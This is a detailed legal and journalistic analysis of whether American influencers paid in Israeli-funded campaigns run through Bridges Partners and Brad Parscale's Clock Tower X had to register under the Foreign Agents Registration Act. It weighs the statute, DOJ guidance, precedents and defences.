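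Parscale rejected the accusation in a statement on 16 July. "Claims that I attacked the [peace deal] or the Administration are false," he wrote, adding that there was not "a single shred of evidence" against him. He said he had begun the effort three years earlier, under President Biden, in response to rising hatred of Jews, and that his FARA filings disclosed everything he did. He had already told Time he had never funded or organised any effort to undermine Trump, including on the ceasefire. He blamed anonymous officials for manufacturing a conflict.

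The filings support part of his defence. The Justice Department publishes copies of what a registrant distributes, which it calls informational materials, and its list for Clock Tower X shows 21 such filings between 21 June and 2 August 2026 alone. This is far more than Bridges Partners is known to have disclosed about its influencers' posts. But if influencers received wording in private chats, a reader could check Parscale's claim to have disclosed everything only by finding that wording in the filings. None of the reports on the dispute mentions anyone finding it.

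The firm did campaign about Iran. The Washington Examiner found in March that the firm's websites had published hundreds of pages of articles in the weeks since the first American and Israeli strikes, many of them defending the war. On 22 April the firm sent an email under the name "The Truth about Iran", telling readers "This is only the beginning" and promising more updates. It filed the email in May (Clock Tower X, 2026).

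That material came out while the United States was fighting alongside Israel. Parscale told the Washington Examiner in March that it matched the administration's policy, which was reasonable at the time. The accusation against him is that the campaign continued in the same direction after Trump wanted a deal. Messages from before 17 June cannot show whether it did, and the reports on the dispute cite no filed item that attacks the agreement.

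The evidence that Parscale's network paid influencers is therefore better than the evidence that he turned them against the deal. Three people described the payments to Time. The second claim rests largely on how officials interpreted similar posts, and one Trump official told the magazine only that they suspected Parscale was behind the effort. Influencers who already opposed the deal could have copied one another or taken their wording from a different group. A senior US intelligence official was more confident and told Time that a foreign country was paying Americans who then tried to "build momentum to change the President's view". Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op now working against Trump* (2026) noted that this official spoke anonymously. A White House spokesperson declined to comment and said they were unaware of the campaign.

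### Did Bridges Partners and Parscale work together?

The American Conservative, a magazine generally critical of American intervention abroad, reported links between the two firms in December 2025. An excerpt in the Ron Paul Institute's *Israel Pays Evangelicals with Trump Ties to Create Pro-Israel Content* (2025) describes a small network of evangelical organisations around Uri Steinberg, the co-owner of Bridges Partners, who had spent a decade at Israel's tourism ministry. As the ministry's commissioner for North America from 2014 to 2018, he worked with American evangelical groups.

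Steinberg is also a director of CityServe Israel, a branch of a California Christian charity that has worked several times with Ivanka Trump. The charity's co-founder hosts a podcast on a Christian network whose shows have featured Steinberg and the evangelist Matt Brown. On 2 September 2025 Bridges Partners paid $7,880 to the Matt Brown Group, a company that manages Brown's content, and $2,000 to another consultant, Mark Forrester. The magazine reported that one of the consultants Bridges Partners paid had links to Parscale.

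The payments were for consulting. The larger one is close to the estimate of $7,000 a post, but it doesn't confirm that estimate or show that Brown, who has a million Facebook followers, posted anything in return. The headline's reference to paying evangelicals to create content is not supported by a consulting fee alone.

A consultant who knows Parscale is also weak evidence of a joint operation, because anyone hiring evangelical consultants with ties to Trump's circle would have a good chance of finding someone who knew his former campaign manager. Stronger evidence would be a payment from one firm to the other, staff registered for both, or influencers who took instructions from both. The reporting on the two firms includes none of these. The firms have different owners, registrations and budgets, and The Intercept's account of where Parscale's firm sent its money does not mention Bridges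 Partners.

The Foreign Ministry hired both firms through Havas, so its officials could have coordinated the work without the firms dealing with each other directly. On present evidence, these were two programmes within a wider Israeli campaign, with some contacts in common, so the Esther Project's planned influencers do not count as members of Parscale's network. Yakoby's statement to Time does not show that he was in the Bridges Partners cohort.

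### Who filed short forms for Clock Tower X

Any influencers that Parscale's firm had registered individually would be named on short forms. The Justice Department's list of Clock Tower X documents from 18 May to 2 August 2026 includes eight people who filed short forms. Yakoby is not one of them. One of the eight described her job as graphic designer, and another gave his as content producer in a form that Clock Tower X (2026) submitted on 27 May. The list gives only names, so it does not show what the other six do.

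It also covers only eleven weeks of a registration that began in September 2025, so an influencer could have filed earlier. The Intercept's count from May makes this less likely. Of the 18 people then on Parscale's team, 14 worked for Convergence Media, a political consulting firm that Shields leads. Another was Salem's vice president for communications, who had registered in October 2025. That left at most three other people, and The Intercept did not identify any of the 18 as an influencer.

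Even the firm's graphic designer registered. She told the U.S. Department of Justice that she was an employee who would work on the account part-time, for a salary that did not depend solely on it. For her duties, she copied the firm's standard description of a campaign against antisemitism, which does not mention design. The form's instructions exempt a registrant's employees and agents only if their work does nothing to further the foreign principal's interests or is secretarial, clerical or similar. Clock Tower X evidently did not think that part-time design work was exempt.

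## The case that the influencers had to register

A part-time graphic designer filed a short form for her work on the Clock Tower X account. None of the influencers in the Bridges Partners cohort had filed one by mid-2026, according to the Quincy Institute. When Cleveland-Stout wrote about the complaint in November 2025, only the firm's co-owner, Uri Steinberg, had registered on its account.

Ben Freeman, who directs the Quincy Institute programme where Cleveland-Stout works, considers the law straightforward. He told Responsible Statecraft that anyone "being paid by a foreign government to influence the American public" on its behalf should register, and that this applied to the influencers if they were "knowingly accepting money from the Israeli government". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican not usually associated with the Quincy Institute, said much the same on One America News.

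The magazine paraphrased the FARA lawyer, who spoke anonymously, as saying that the influencers themselves must register. But in the direct quotation, the lawyer said more cautiously that anyone distributing such material "would need to be disclosed somewhere, including potentially by filing a short form registration". That wording would also allow the firm to disclose the influencers instead.

The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen made the argument in a formal complaint, which appears in full in Public Citizen's *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents*. The complaint cites the right parts of the statute but applies them in only a few sentences, and it omits the words that would help its case most.

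### From the Foreign Ministry to the influencer

Section 611(b) of the law, as given in the Department of Justice's *FARA Index and Act*, defines a foreign principal to include the government of a foreign country, so Israel's government qualifies. Steinberg named it as the principal on his form.

Section 611(c) defines an agent as someone who acts as a foreign principal's agent, representative, employee or servant, or who acts for one in any other way at its "order, request, or under the direction or control". An influencer could argue that no Israeli official ever asked for anything, and that the request came from Bridges Partners, which is an American company on paper. The certificate in Bridges Partners' *Exhibit C* (2025) shows that it was formed in Delaware on 3 June 2025, and the firm gave a Washington address. Under section 611(b), a company is not a foreign principal if it is organised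 in the United States and has its main place of business there.

The definition of an agent closes this gap. It also covers someone who acts for "a person any of whose activities" a foreign principal directly or indirectly supervises, directs, controls, finances or subsidises, "in whole or in major part". The foreign government needs to finance only most of one activity, not the whole company. The word "indirectly" covers money that passes through intermediaries.

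Middle East Eye describes the payments as running from the ministry to Havas in Germany and then to Bridges Partners. The statute applies to each link as follows:

- The Foreign Ministry is part of a foreign government and so a foreign principal.
- Havas Media Group Germany is probably a foreign principal too, because section 611(b) includes companies organised or based abroad.
- Bridges Partners is an American company whose influencer campaign Israel financed through Havas. It accepted that it was an agent by registering.
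- An influencer who posted at the request of Bridges Partners acted for a company with an activity that a foreign principal financed.

The Justice Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Administration and Enforcement of Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, as Amended*, go further and count a financed intermediary as a foreign principal itself. On that reading, an influencer working for Bridges Partners was working for a foreign principal, wherever the company was formed. The complaint mentions Havas and Bridges Partners, but its summary of section 611(c) omits the words about intermediaries. Without those words, it has to show that the influencers acted at the direction of Israel itself, which is harder.

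The case still has to show that the influencers acted at someone's order or request. The law firm Covington & Burling, which advises clients on FARA, writes in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026) that a contract or payment is not necessary but is strong evidence of agency. The Justice Department has told its inspector general that it looks for "tasking" by the foreign principal. The Bridges Partners plan set a number of posts for each phase and a schedule for recruiting people. An influencer who agreed to do part of that work would have accepted a task, which is enough under the statute's wording, though how courts test for agency is a separate matter.

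HonestReporting found that each section of the order carried the words "No Contract". This weakens the case for registration less than it weakens the $7,000 estimate, because under section 611(c)(2) a person who agrees to act as an agent is one "whether or not pursuant to contractual relationship". It also does not matter whether the influencers believed what they posted. FARA covers a sincere supporter who posts at Israel's request, but not one who posts the same words unprompted.

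### What kind of work the posts were

Section 611(c) also lists the kinds of work that make someone an agent. The complaint relies on three of them: engaging in political activities, acting as a "publicity agent", and acting as an "information-service employee".

Under Section 611(o), political activities include anything a person believes will influence, or intends to influence, "any section of the public within the United States" about American policy or about the "political or public interests, policies, or relations" of a foreign government. This is much wider than lobbying, so a video defending Israel's conduct in Gaza would qualify even if it never mentioned Congress or American aid. The regulations also treat an effort to keep a policy as an effort to change it, so urging Americans to go on arming Israel would count as a political activity even though the United States already does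 so.

Steinberg appears to have accepted that his part of the work was political, even though the "cultural interchange" he promised to promote doesn't sound political. He repeated that phrase in a space on the U.S. Department of Justice form reserved for people who answer yes to a question about political activity. The form's examples of such activity include "perception management, public relations" and preparing or distributing informational materials. If managing the campaign was a political activity, making its posts presumably was too.

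The definition of a publicity agent in section 611(h) has no political element. It covers anyone who engages "directly or indirectly in the publication or dissemination" of "matter of any kind", whether by advertising, broadcasts, films "or otherwise". Read literally, it would cover someone paid to make a video about restaurants in Tel Aviv. Some courts read FARA's triggers literally. Covington cites a 2019 case in which a federal court in Florida held that a company had to register as a publicity agent because it had agreed to broadcast a government-owned news agency's radio programmes.

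The Justice Department has applied the same label to media work. ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* reports that in February 2024 the department told a media consultant for a foreign religious organisation to register, finding that the consultant was a publicity agent and an information-service employee and engaged in political activities. Section 611(i) defines an information-service employee as someone who distributes information about a foreign country's political, economic, social, cultural or other conditions. Calling the Esther Project a cultural programme brings it within this definition.

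These other definitions may give the complaint less independent support than they seem to. Covington writes that the Department has treated the test for political activities as part of some of FARA's other triggers. If it did the same for publicity agents, influencers who made only cultural posts might fall outside the law. Nobody has identified the posts, so the number of purely cultural ones is unknown. But Israel was losing support over a war, and it is hard to believe that its Foreign Ministry budgeted up to $900,000 for cultural posts alone.

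The work must also take place within the United States. JTA reported that Bridges Partners' job was to recruit influencers based there. The Justice Department also reads this condition broadly. In one opinion, it found it sufficient that a company's online platform was "clearly viewable in the United States".

### Ten days to register

Under section 612(a), a new agent has ten days to file a registration statement. The Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that nobody may start acting as an agent before registering. An influencer who agreed on 1 July 2025 to take part therefore had to file by 11 July, or before the first post if that came sooner.

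The duty to register continues from day to day after that. Under the statute's wording, it also remains after the work ends, although a 2024 appeals court ruling limits how the Department can enforce it against former agents. The end of the campaign in November 2025 would not have excused an influencer from filing for the months before.

Because the duty to register continues over time, Freeman's condition that the influencers knew where the money came from is easier to meet. In July, an influencer might have believed that Bridges Partners was an ordinary American marketing company. That would have been hard to believe after 30 September, when news outlets in several countries reported who its client was. Anyone who kept posting for the firm in October had good reason to ask about registration.

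Bridges Partners may have missed its own ten-day deadline for registering. It registered on 26 September, although its invoices covered a period starting in June. If it had agreed to do the work by the end of June, it was about eleven weeks late. The firm may have counted from a later date. The list of costs that Cleveland-Stout used ends on 16 September, ten days before the registration, which would make sense if the firm's lawyers thought the duty to register arose that day. That position would be easiest to defend if no influencer had posted by then.

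### Full registration or a short form

Commentators often say that the influencers should have "registered as foreign agents" without specifying which filing they mean. An individual who deals with a foreign principal independently needs to file a full registration, which costs $305, plus $305 for each supplement, due every six months.

Someone who works under an existing registrant can usually file a short form, which is free and needs no exhibits or supplements. The instruction on Steinberg's form applies to "Each partner, officer, director, associate, employee, and agent of a registrant". The form makes exceptions for clerical work and for people who do nothing to further the foreign principal's interests. Neither exception fits an influencer whom Bridges Partners paid to post for Israel, since the posts were the purpose of the campaign.

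Being freelance wouldn't by itself exempt an influencer from the instruction, because the form has boxes for consultants and subcontractors. Taking the money through a company, as many influencers do, wouldn't help either. When a registrant's agent is a company, the regulations require a short form from each person there who works directly on the foreign principal's behalf.

The same instruction applies to Yair Levi, who owns the other half of Bridges Partners and signed its operating agreement. If Cleveland-Stout's count was complete, Levi had not registered by the time of the complaint. Under the law, he would be exempt only if he did no work that furthered Israel's interests, or if any such work was only clerical.

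Short forms are routine. In the second half of 2024, the Department of Justice had 2,461 on file for 527 registrants, an average of almost five each. Another 14 to 18 would have increased the total by less than 1%.

The influencers might have found the form less trivial, since they would have had to disclose their home address, any recent political donations and the compensation they had received or would receive. Their filings would have shown what each of them earned, and a change in pay would have required a new form within ten days. If the complaint is right about the law, proper filings would have prevented much of the dispute over $7,000 a post.

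### What Bridges Partners had to disclose

Bridges Partners had disclosure duties of its own, whether or not the influencers had to file. The complaint asserts that section 612(a) required the firm to name them, but it doesn't identify which of the section's eleven numbered items imposes that duty. Some fit poorly. Item 3 requires a list of employees, and the influencers were probably contractors. Item 4 requires the registrant to disclose the agreements that make it a foreign agent, which would be the firm's agreement with Havas, not its agreements with influencers.

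Item 9 is a more promising basis for the complaint's request to see the influencers' contracts. It covers agreements "by reason of which" the registrant performs work that requires it to register. Bridges Partners could deliver posts only by engaging people to make them, so its agreements with the influencers arguably qualify, though the wording doesn't clearly cover subcontracts.

The best basis for demanding names is item 8, which requires a "detailed statement" of what the registrant spent on its foreign work in the previous sixty days. Under the regulations, a detailed statement must be specific enough for "meaningful public evaluation of each of the significant steps" the registrant took. Choosing which Americans to pay was surely a significant step, and the public could learn very little about that choice from a single total for influencers.

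The American Conservative, in the excerpt that the Ron Paul Institute published, identified two consultants whom Bridges Partners paid on 2 September. If the firm counted its sixty days back from 16 September, its list of payments should start on 18 July, by which time the first influencers were supposed to be posting. Yet none of the reports on the filing mentions a payment to an influencer for posts. Perhaps the firm had not paid any influencers by mid-September, in which case Cleveland-Stout's headline was premature. Otherwise the list was incomplete, and the complaint against the firm is stronger than the people who made it realised.

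Bridges Partners should be able to settle this from its own files. The regulations require a registrant to record the names and addresses of everyone it paid, with the amounts and dates, and the names of its agents, so if the firm paid influencers and followed this rule, its files list them. A registrant must preserve these records for three years after its registration ends, and Justice Department officials may inspect them.

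### The label on each post

Under Section 614(b), a foreign agent in the United States who must register may not transmit informational materials, or "cause" someone else to transmit them, without a conspicuous statement. By registering, Bridges Partners accepted that it was such an agent. If it paid an influencer to publish a post for Israel, it caused that post to go out and had to make sure the post carried the statement. This may be the strongest part of the case, because the statement was required even if the influencer had no duty to register.

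The Justice Department prescribes the wording of the disclosure. For the Esther Project, it would have been something like: "This material is distributed by Bridges Partners LLC on behalf of the Government of Israel. Additional information is available at the Department of Justice, Washington, DC." An ordinary "paid partnership" tag would not be enough, because it doesn't have to mention a foreign government or tell viewers where to find the filings.

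Rod Blagojevich, the former governor of Illinois, has shown how a social media post can comply. He is a registered agent of the Republic of Srpska, a political entity within Bosnia. One of his posts on X, reproduced by Responsible Statecraft, included the statement, so readers could see that he was speaking for a foreign client. The statement didn't stop him from making his argument, and the Department notes that FARA does not limit the content of anyone's speech. Freeman called the statement "basically the foreign influence equivalent" of sponsorship labels on social media.

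A written post on X is easy to label, but most of the Esther Project's output was probably video. The Department wants the label at the start of a video, as text that stays on screen long enough to read. The experts Responsible Statecraft consulted thought a statement on the influencer's profile would also be acceptable. That seems too lenient, because the regulations require the label at the beginning of the material, and most people who watch a TikTok video never open its creator's profile.

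The regulations are old enough to leave some doubt about how to label social media posts. The Department last amended them in 2007, and it later asked the public how to label posts where "text space is limited". The Campaign Legal Center (2022) recommended a shortened statement embedded in the post, but the regulations in force in July 2026 contained no such provision. An influencer could reasonably be unsure whether a shortened label was acceptable, but this does not justify omitting the label.

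Agents must also send the Department a copy of what they distribute, normally within 48 hours. Clock Tower X's filings show how this works for social media. On 6 August 2026 the Department received Allyvia's *Calendar List View Export* (2026), a printout from a scheduling tool with posts from one of the firm's websites, published on 4 August. One was about what America gets back for the billions it sends to Israel. The filing was slightly late, arriving more than 61 hours after that post, going by the times on the document. Still, anyone can read the post and see which registrant was behind it.

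### The search for labelled posts

In early October 2025, Responsible Statecraft searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard statement naming Bridges Partners and found no immediate results. Cleveland-Stout then told Greenwald, in the interview that acTVism transcribed, that the influencers were not identifying their posts as distributed for Israel. The search supports that claim but does not prove it.

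Search tools on these platforms mainly find written words, so they can easily miss a label that appears only inside a video, where the Department wants it. A label might also have named Havas or the influencer instead of the firm, or misspelled the firm's name, as the complaint does when it first mentions the firm as "Bridge Partners". The magazine did not mention checking YouTube or Threads, although Middle East Eye lists both among the platforms where the influencers were due to post.

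There may also have been no posts to find. Until someone matches a post to the campaign, the search results cannot show whether the influencers broke the labelling rule or never started posting.

The failure to find labels means more if there were many posts. If the whole cohort made only 75 to 90 by the end of September, a quick search could have missed every label. On JTA's reading of the plan, there would have been 600 to 900, and it would be surprising if they were all labeled and nobody noticed. The Justice Department's register is a better place to look, because copies of the posts should be on file there under Bridges Partners' registration number, but none have come to light.

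## The case that registration was not required, or has not been shown to be

No influencer has publicly acknowledged working for Bridges Partners, so nobody has answered the complaint on the cohort's behalf. Eyal Yakoby and Brad Parscale have defended pro-Israel influencers in the press, and HonestReporting has defended the Esther Project as ordinary public diplomacy, but none of them made a detailed legal argument. Covington calls FARA a "famously vague criminal statute", and courts have rarely interpreted it, so a defence lawyer could make a stronger case than they did.

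### When a paid speaker becomes an agent

The lawyer would probably start with agency, which depends on a request or direction, not on payment itself. If payment alone were enough, a commentator who sold newsletter subscriptions to an embassy would have to register.

The leading decision on what counts as a request is the Second Circuit's *Attorney General v. Irish Northern Aid Committee* (1982). The committee, an American group, had registered in 1971 as the agent of an organisation in Belfast. The government sued because it had not named the Irish Republican Army (IRA) as its principal. The court rejected the committee's argument that it could be the IRA's agent only if the IRA controlled it. Control matters in ordinary agency law because an agent can bind the principal, for example to a contract. FARA exists to inform the public, so acting at a foreign principal's request can be enough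 to make a group its agent.

The judges then limited what counts as a request, which they described as falling "somewhere between a command and a plea". They considered whether the principal had singled out particular people and how specific the requested action was. Americans who sent food and clothing to Italian earthquake victims were not agents of Italy. But a small, identifiable group that follows "a particular course of conduct" set by a foreign principal could be its agents. The opinion also quotes an example from Philip Heymann, a senior Justice Department official, in which a congressman who hears Turkish officials make their case on a visit, and supports it when he gets home, does not become Turkey's agent.

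The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Scope of Agency Under FARA*, guidance from May 2020, builds on that decision. The Department asks whether a person's work can be "fairly attributed" to the foreign principal. It accepts that even a request must involve some power over the person or some sense of obligation. Besides the court's two considerations, it weighs:

- whether money, favours or threats accompanied the request
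- whether the person was advancing interests of their own
- whether the person already held the view
- how close the relationship was, including whether it was ongoing, coordinated or in writing, and whether the person received feedback.

Under this guidance, payment makes agency more likely but does not prove it. Payment can still count heavily, as in the Department's example of Billy Carter, President Jimmy Carter's brother, who accepted a loan of at least $200,000 from Libya and repeatedly lobbied US officials. He may well have wanted better relations with Libya anyway, but Heymann told the Senate in 1980 that the money made Carter's earlier conduct look less independent and put him under an obligation for the future. On that reasoning, a large payment could help make someone an agent even without detailed instructions.

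In a footnote to the guidance, the Department declined to interpret the clause about people who work for an intermediary that a foreign principal finances. This gap helps the influencers, since the government would probably need that clause because the cohort dealt with Bridges Partners. A lawyer could argue that an influencer felt obliged only to an American marketing firm, not to Israel. That argument is difficult because the clause expressly covers acting at the intermediary's request. An influencer who didn't know about Israel's role would have a better defence against prosecution because, as Responsible Statecraft noted, criminal penalties require a wilful violation.

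The government has sued over this kind of chain before. In 1976 it asked a court to make the publisher of The Irish People, a weekly newspaper, register as a foreign agent. According to the opinion on Justia, the government alleged that the Irish Northern Aid Committee, an admitted foreign agent, controlled and partly financed the publisher.

### A script, a grant and a group chat

The government would have its easiest case if an agency picked an influencer, sent the text of a video about Gaza and paid for the post. The client would have chosen the person and the exact action, and if the agency approved a draft, it would be giving feedback too. Changing a few lines would not make the influencer independent. The influencer's lawyer could still argue that the influencer did not know who the client was, or that an exemption applied. But reports on the Bridges Partners order describe a schedule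 and numbers of posts, and do not mention a script.

Agency is harder to judge when the influencer already held the views they are paid to express, because it depends on what the fee buys. If the client orders five videos a month about Israel but leaves the content to the influencer, a court would probably still find agency, because the client has chosen the person, the subject and the number of videos. The defence is much stronger if the client pays the influencer to carry on as before, without ordering or reviewing posts, because the influencer is then not following any particular course of conduct set by the client.

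Advisory opinions that the U.S. Department of Justice cites in its guidance offer some support to each side. An honorary consul raising money for a memorial in a foreign country did not have to register, because the project was the consul's own idea. But the Department told an American organisation to register after finding that it got 30 to 50 percent of its funding from a foreign government, although its advocacy was for Americans from that country and only "coincidentally" served the government. An influencer who relied on Israeli grants would look more like that organisation than like the consul.

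Time's sources described a third arrangement, in which influencers received suggested wording and earned money according to engagement. A lawyer would stress that the wording was only suggested, because someone who is free to ignore it is responding to something closer to a plea than a command. American campaigns often send talking points to supporters, and social media platforms pay people according to their audience without telling them what to say. But these suggestions went to selected people in private chats and included actual words to post, and pay based on engagement gives continual feedback on performance.

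Common Dreams quotes Time as reporting that the influencers were "compensated based on the impressions and engagement their content generated", which leaves open whether all their posts earned money or only those on the campaign's themes. If only posts on those themes did, ignoring the suggestions meant giving up the pay, and the suggestions were close to orders. If all posts did, the arrangement was closer to a subsidy. The government would also have to connect the money or the requests to Israel, and Parscale denies hiring influencers for Israel.

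### The argument from sincere belief

Yakoby may well have promoted only views he already held, as he claims. Parscale's broader claim, reported by Ynetnews, that conservative support for Israel "existed long before this campaign" may well be true too. Many American conservatives support Israel, and an agency would have little reason to hire people who needed persuading.

The statute has no exception for sincere speakers, but sincerity is somewhat relevant under the Justice Department's guidance. The Department takes its "ultimate test" from Heymann, who asked whether it was fair to conclude that a person "is not simply stating his or her own views". A defence lawyer would therefore look for posts showing that the influencer made the same arguments just as often before being paid. If the influencer's posting did not change after the payments began, it would be harder to attribute the later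 posts to Israel.

That evidence would matter more in an international court. In *The Posting Wars*, a New York University law journal article, Slon (2026) considers whether a tribunal could hold Israel responsible for posts it paid for. Slon concludes that this is unlikely unless someone proves that the influencer would not have made the posts without Israel's payment or direction. FARA can apply without such proof. Registration discloses a relationship to the audience and doesn't make a foreign government liable for what an influencer writes.

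The Department's reply to the argument from belief is that lobbyists often agree with their clients and are still agents. Parscale, for example, told the Washington Examiner that he had not acted "because of any government agenda", yet his firm registered. Payment can also change how much a sincere person says and when. Someone who would have posted about Israel once a week might post every day for a fee, and viewers would want to know why.

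### Commerce, culture and the press

Section 613(d)(1) exempts people from registering under FARA for "private and nonpolitical activities" that further the foreign principal's genuine trade or commerce. Influencers make sponsored posts as a business, but the exemption depends on the principal's business, and a foreign ministry trying to improve its country's reputation is not engaged in trade or commerce.

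The most helpful precedent for the defence is an opinion of December 2024, which Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes. A foreign ambassador planned to pay $200,000 for a 20 percent stake in an American company, which would use the money to develop feature films. The Justice Department decided that the company would be acting as a publicity agent but was exempt under section 613(d)(1). So an American company can sometimes make media with a foreign official's money without registering. But the ambassador was buying part of a business that might make a profit, whereas Israel's Foreign Ministry was paying for posts. The opinion is also awkward to rely on, because it was one of 17 that the Department published in October 2025 and took down less than a week later.

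Section 613(d)(2) exempts work that does not serve "predominantly a foreign interest". The regulations apply this exemption to political work that furthers a foreign company's commercial operations. A lawyer might argue that the influencers qualify because their client was Havas, whose business is advertising. But the exemption is unavailable if a foreign government directs the work, or if the work directly promotes that government's public or political interests.

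Morrison Foerster reports that in April 2025 the Department refused the exemption to an American firm in a similar position. Two foreign governments had hired a foreign company to help recover assets, and that company had subcontracted the American part of the work to the American firm. The Department found that the American firm's work would promote the governments' interests. Israel's money reached Bridges Partners by a similar route, and the purpose of Bridges Partners' work was more openly political.

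The exemption might fit better if the influencers were fighting antisemitism in the United States, as Yakoby said he was. A June 2025 opinion on ICNL's list found that an American nonprofit was an agent but did not have to register. The nonprofit continued a foreign organisation's mission, but its work focused "entirely on addressing conduct and harms in the United States". Antisemitism in American schools or on American streets is surely such a harm.

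But Israel's role as the client weakens the comparison. Parscale's campaign was also meant to keep young conservatives on Israel's side, which is plainly an Israeli interest. The test may change, because the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amending and Clarifying Foreign Agents Registration Act Regulations* proposes new limits on exemptions. According to Covington, the Department would weigh all the circumstances to decide whether domestic or foreign interests predominated. An influencer who took Israel's money to defend its conduct in Gaza would probably not qualify for an exemption under either the current or the proposed test.

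FARA has no general exemption for the "cultural interchange" that Steinberg promised on his form to the U.S. Department of Justice. The closest exemption covers people engaged solely in religious, academic or scientific pursuits or the fine arts, and under the regulations, anyone who engages in political activities is ineligible. A paid influencer campaign seems unlikely to qualify.

Steinberg's phrase would be more useful as evidence that the posts were not political at all. If they were not, the government would probably have to rely on FARA's definition of a publicity agent. Morrison Foerster writes that the Department has historically used that definition only together with political activities. In December 2020 a senior official suggested a higher standard for cases that rested on the definition alone. An influencer whose posts were purely cultural would therefore have a respectable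 defence, but anyone who defended the war could not use it.

A lawyer might also cite section 611(d), which excludes American news organisations from the definition of an agent when they are doing genuine journalism. It lets them accept advertisements, so an influencer with a news programme could compare a sponsored post to a newspaper advertisement. The exclusion applies only if Americans own at least 80 percent of the organisation and no foreign principal, or agent who has to register, directs, finances or subsidises it. A publication must also have ownership information on file with the Postal Service.

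A news company that sold Bridges Partners one clearly labelled advertisement would have a reasonable claim to the exclusion. An influencer who personally made posts for the campaign would have a weaker one, and claiming editorial independence might not help. According to JD Supra, the Department decided in 2018 that CGTN America, the American arm of a Chinese state broadcaster, had to register despite claiming such independence. The Department relied partly on an instruction in a style guide for reporters to "include China's point-of-view". No comparable instruction from Bridges Partners to an influencer has come to light, which helps the influencers' case.

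### Is this ordinary public diplomacy?

HonestReporting defends the Esther Project as "transparent, routine, and defensive" and compares such work to a press office. Many governments try to improve their image abroad, and Israel's Foreign Ministry openly runs a digital diplomacy operation. HonestReporting also has a point about transparency, since the public learned of the campaign from Bridges Partners' own filing. Parscale defends his own work the same way. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner in March 2026, because his firm's filings had already disclosed its websites.

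Craig Holman of Public Citizen, one of the groups behind the complaint, told the newspaper that Israel's efforts were "anything but normal lobbying activity", citing the use of influencers and the attempt to manipulate search results. But whether the work is normal has little to do with whether FARA applies. Registered agents do routine work every day, and an unusual campaign could still be exempt.

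The argument's comparison with a press office is easier to challenge. People know whom an embassy spokesperson works for. Section 613 exempts accredited diplomats, along with certain other foreign officials whose duties are on record at the State Department. The exemption for those other officials excludes publicity agents and US citizens, so an American influencer could hardly qualify as part of Israel's press office.

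Viewers also learn little about an individual post from a firm's disclosure. In November 2025 Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* reported that no influencer appeared to have acknowledged working for Israel. Individuals do register for other Israeli contracts. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, two people filed short forms on 24 June 2026 under Sniper Advertising Services, a contractor for Israel's tourism and foreign ministries. If the Esther Project was equally routine, its influencers could have filed the same form, though the project may never have hired any.

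### The First Amendment

A registered agent must label political speech and give the government a copy. Covington calls the label "stigmatizing", and many viewers would probably think less of a video that carried one. Fear of prosecution could also deter people from speaking at all, especially when they cannot tell whether a request from a foreign contact has made them agents.

FARA's breadth affects more than influencers. In *Justice Department Reveals Some of How It Interprets Foreign Influence Law*, the government watchdog group POGO warns that the law could cover organisations such as Greenpeace and Amnesty International, which may receive some foreign money while trying to change US policy, even if no foreign power benefits. An administration could also use a broad law selectively. In September 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to use FARA against groups with foreign ties whose activities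 the administration considers political violence or intimidation.

Congress and the courts have taken these concerns seriously. The House report on the 1966 amendments, which the Second Circuit quotes, says the law should not cover people whose "normal exercise" of free speech happens to benefit a foreign interest. In 1986 another appeals court wrote that Congress did not want registration to stifle debate among citizens who sympathise with foreigners but are not directed by them. The Justice Department quotes that passage in its guidance on who counts as an agent, and agrees that the standards must be clear because they affect protected speech.

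These are good reasons to read "request" narrowly and to protect unpaid supporters. They are less persuasive for someone who agreed to post in exchange for a foreign government's money. FARA still lets that person publish the posts but requires a label. In Meese v. Keene (1987), the Supreme Court rejected a First Amendment challenge to the term "political propaganda", which FARA then applied to some of the material it regulated. The label FARA now requires is more neutral.

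A 1972 Supreme Court dissent, which FindLaw reproduces, drew a similar line. The Court had declined to hear a dispute over the Irish Northern Aid Committee's records, and the dissent objected that the government was demanding more than FARA allowed. It distinguished the committee from a "well-financed agent of an established government" that spends heavily to sway public opinion. That distinction does not help people working on a campaign that Israel's Foreign Ministry financed.

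### No proof against any individual

The best defence for now may be the lack of evidence. The government won the Irish Northern Aid case without a trial largely because it had correspondence from the committee's own files, and the committee offered no evidence in reply. Nothing similar is public about the Bridges Partners cohort. Public Citizen and the Quincy Institute assert in their complaint that the influencers acted "at the direction and with compensation from" Israel. But they rely on the firm's plan and Netanyahu's talk in New York, and do not quote an instruction to any influencer or identify a payment to one.

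Slon explores whether paid posts in Israel's campaign could amount to incitement to genocide, but does not treat the alleged FARA violations as fact. Slon calls the allegation "at worst, colorable", a legal term for a claim plausible enough to be worth hearing. Slon also cites a Middle East Eye report that activists are suing Israel's public diplomacy directorate for millions in unpaid fees, so someone who was promised money may not have received it.

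Non-payment would not be a complete defence, because a person can become an agent by agreeing to act as one. But someone Bridges Partners hoped to recruit had no duty to register if they said no or never heard from the firm. Nobody has yet produced an agreement with any of the planned influencers.

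## How other influencers with foreign backing were treated

Yoav Davis, a pro-Israel influencer who founded the Instagram page Jews of NY, registered his firm, Davis Media NY, on 12 October 2025. His filing made public two contracts for work on Israel's behalf. This is the closest known case to the Esther Project, but two less similar cases also help show which facts matter. In the Tenet Media case, Russian money allegedly reached American commentators who say they did not know its source. In August 2025, influencers accepted a trip to Israel partly funded by its Foreign Ministry, but apparently received no fees.

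### Yoav Davis registered, nearly 21 months after his work began

The first contract, which Davis included in an exhibit for the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), was an order from the German arm of Havas for $8,000 of consulting and social media promotion between 16 and 31 January 2024. The order named Lapam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, as the client and "Swords of Iron", Israel's official name for the Gaza war, as the campaign. Davis described the work as a "Hostage awareness campaign".

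Davis gave 16 January 2024 as the date of the agreement. Under the ten-day rule, which appears in a footnote on the same form, he had to register by 26 January. Havas dated its order 29 February, four weeks after the work ended, but even counting from then he was 19 months late. He filed 12 days after the first articles on the Esther Project appeared, so the publicity may have prompted him. None of the reports on him mentions a penalty for the delay.

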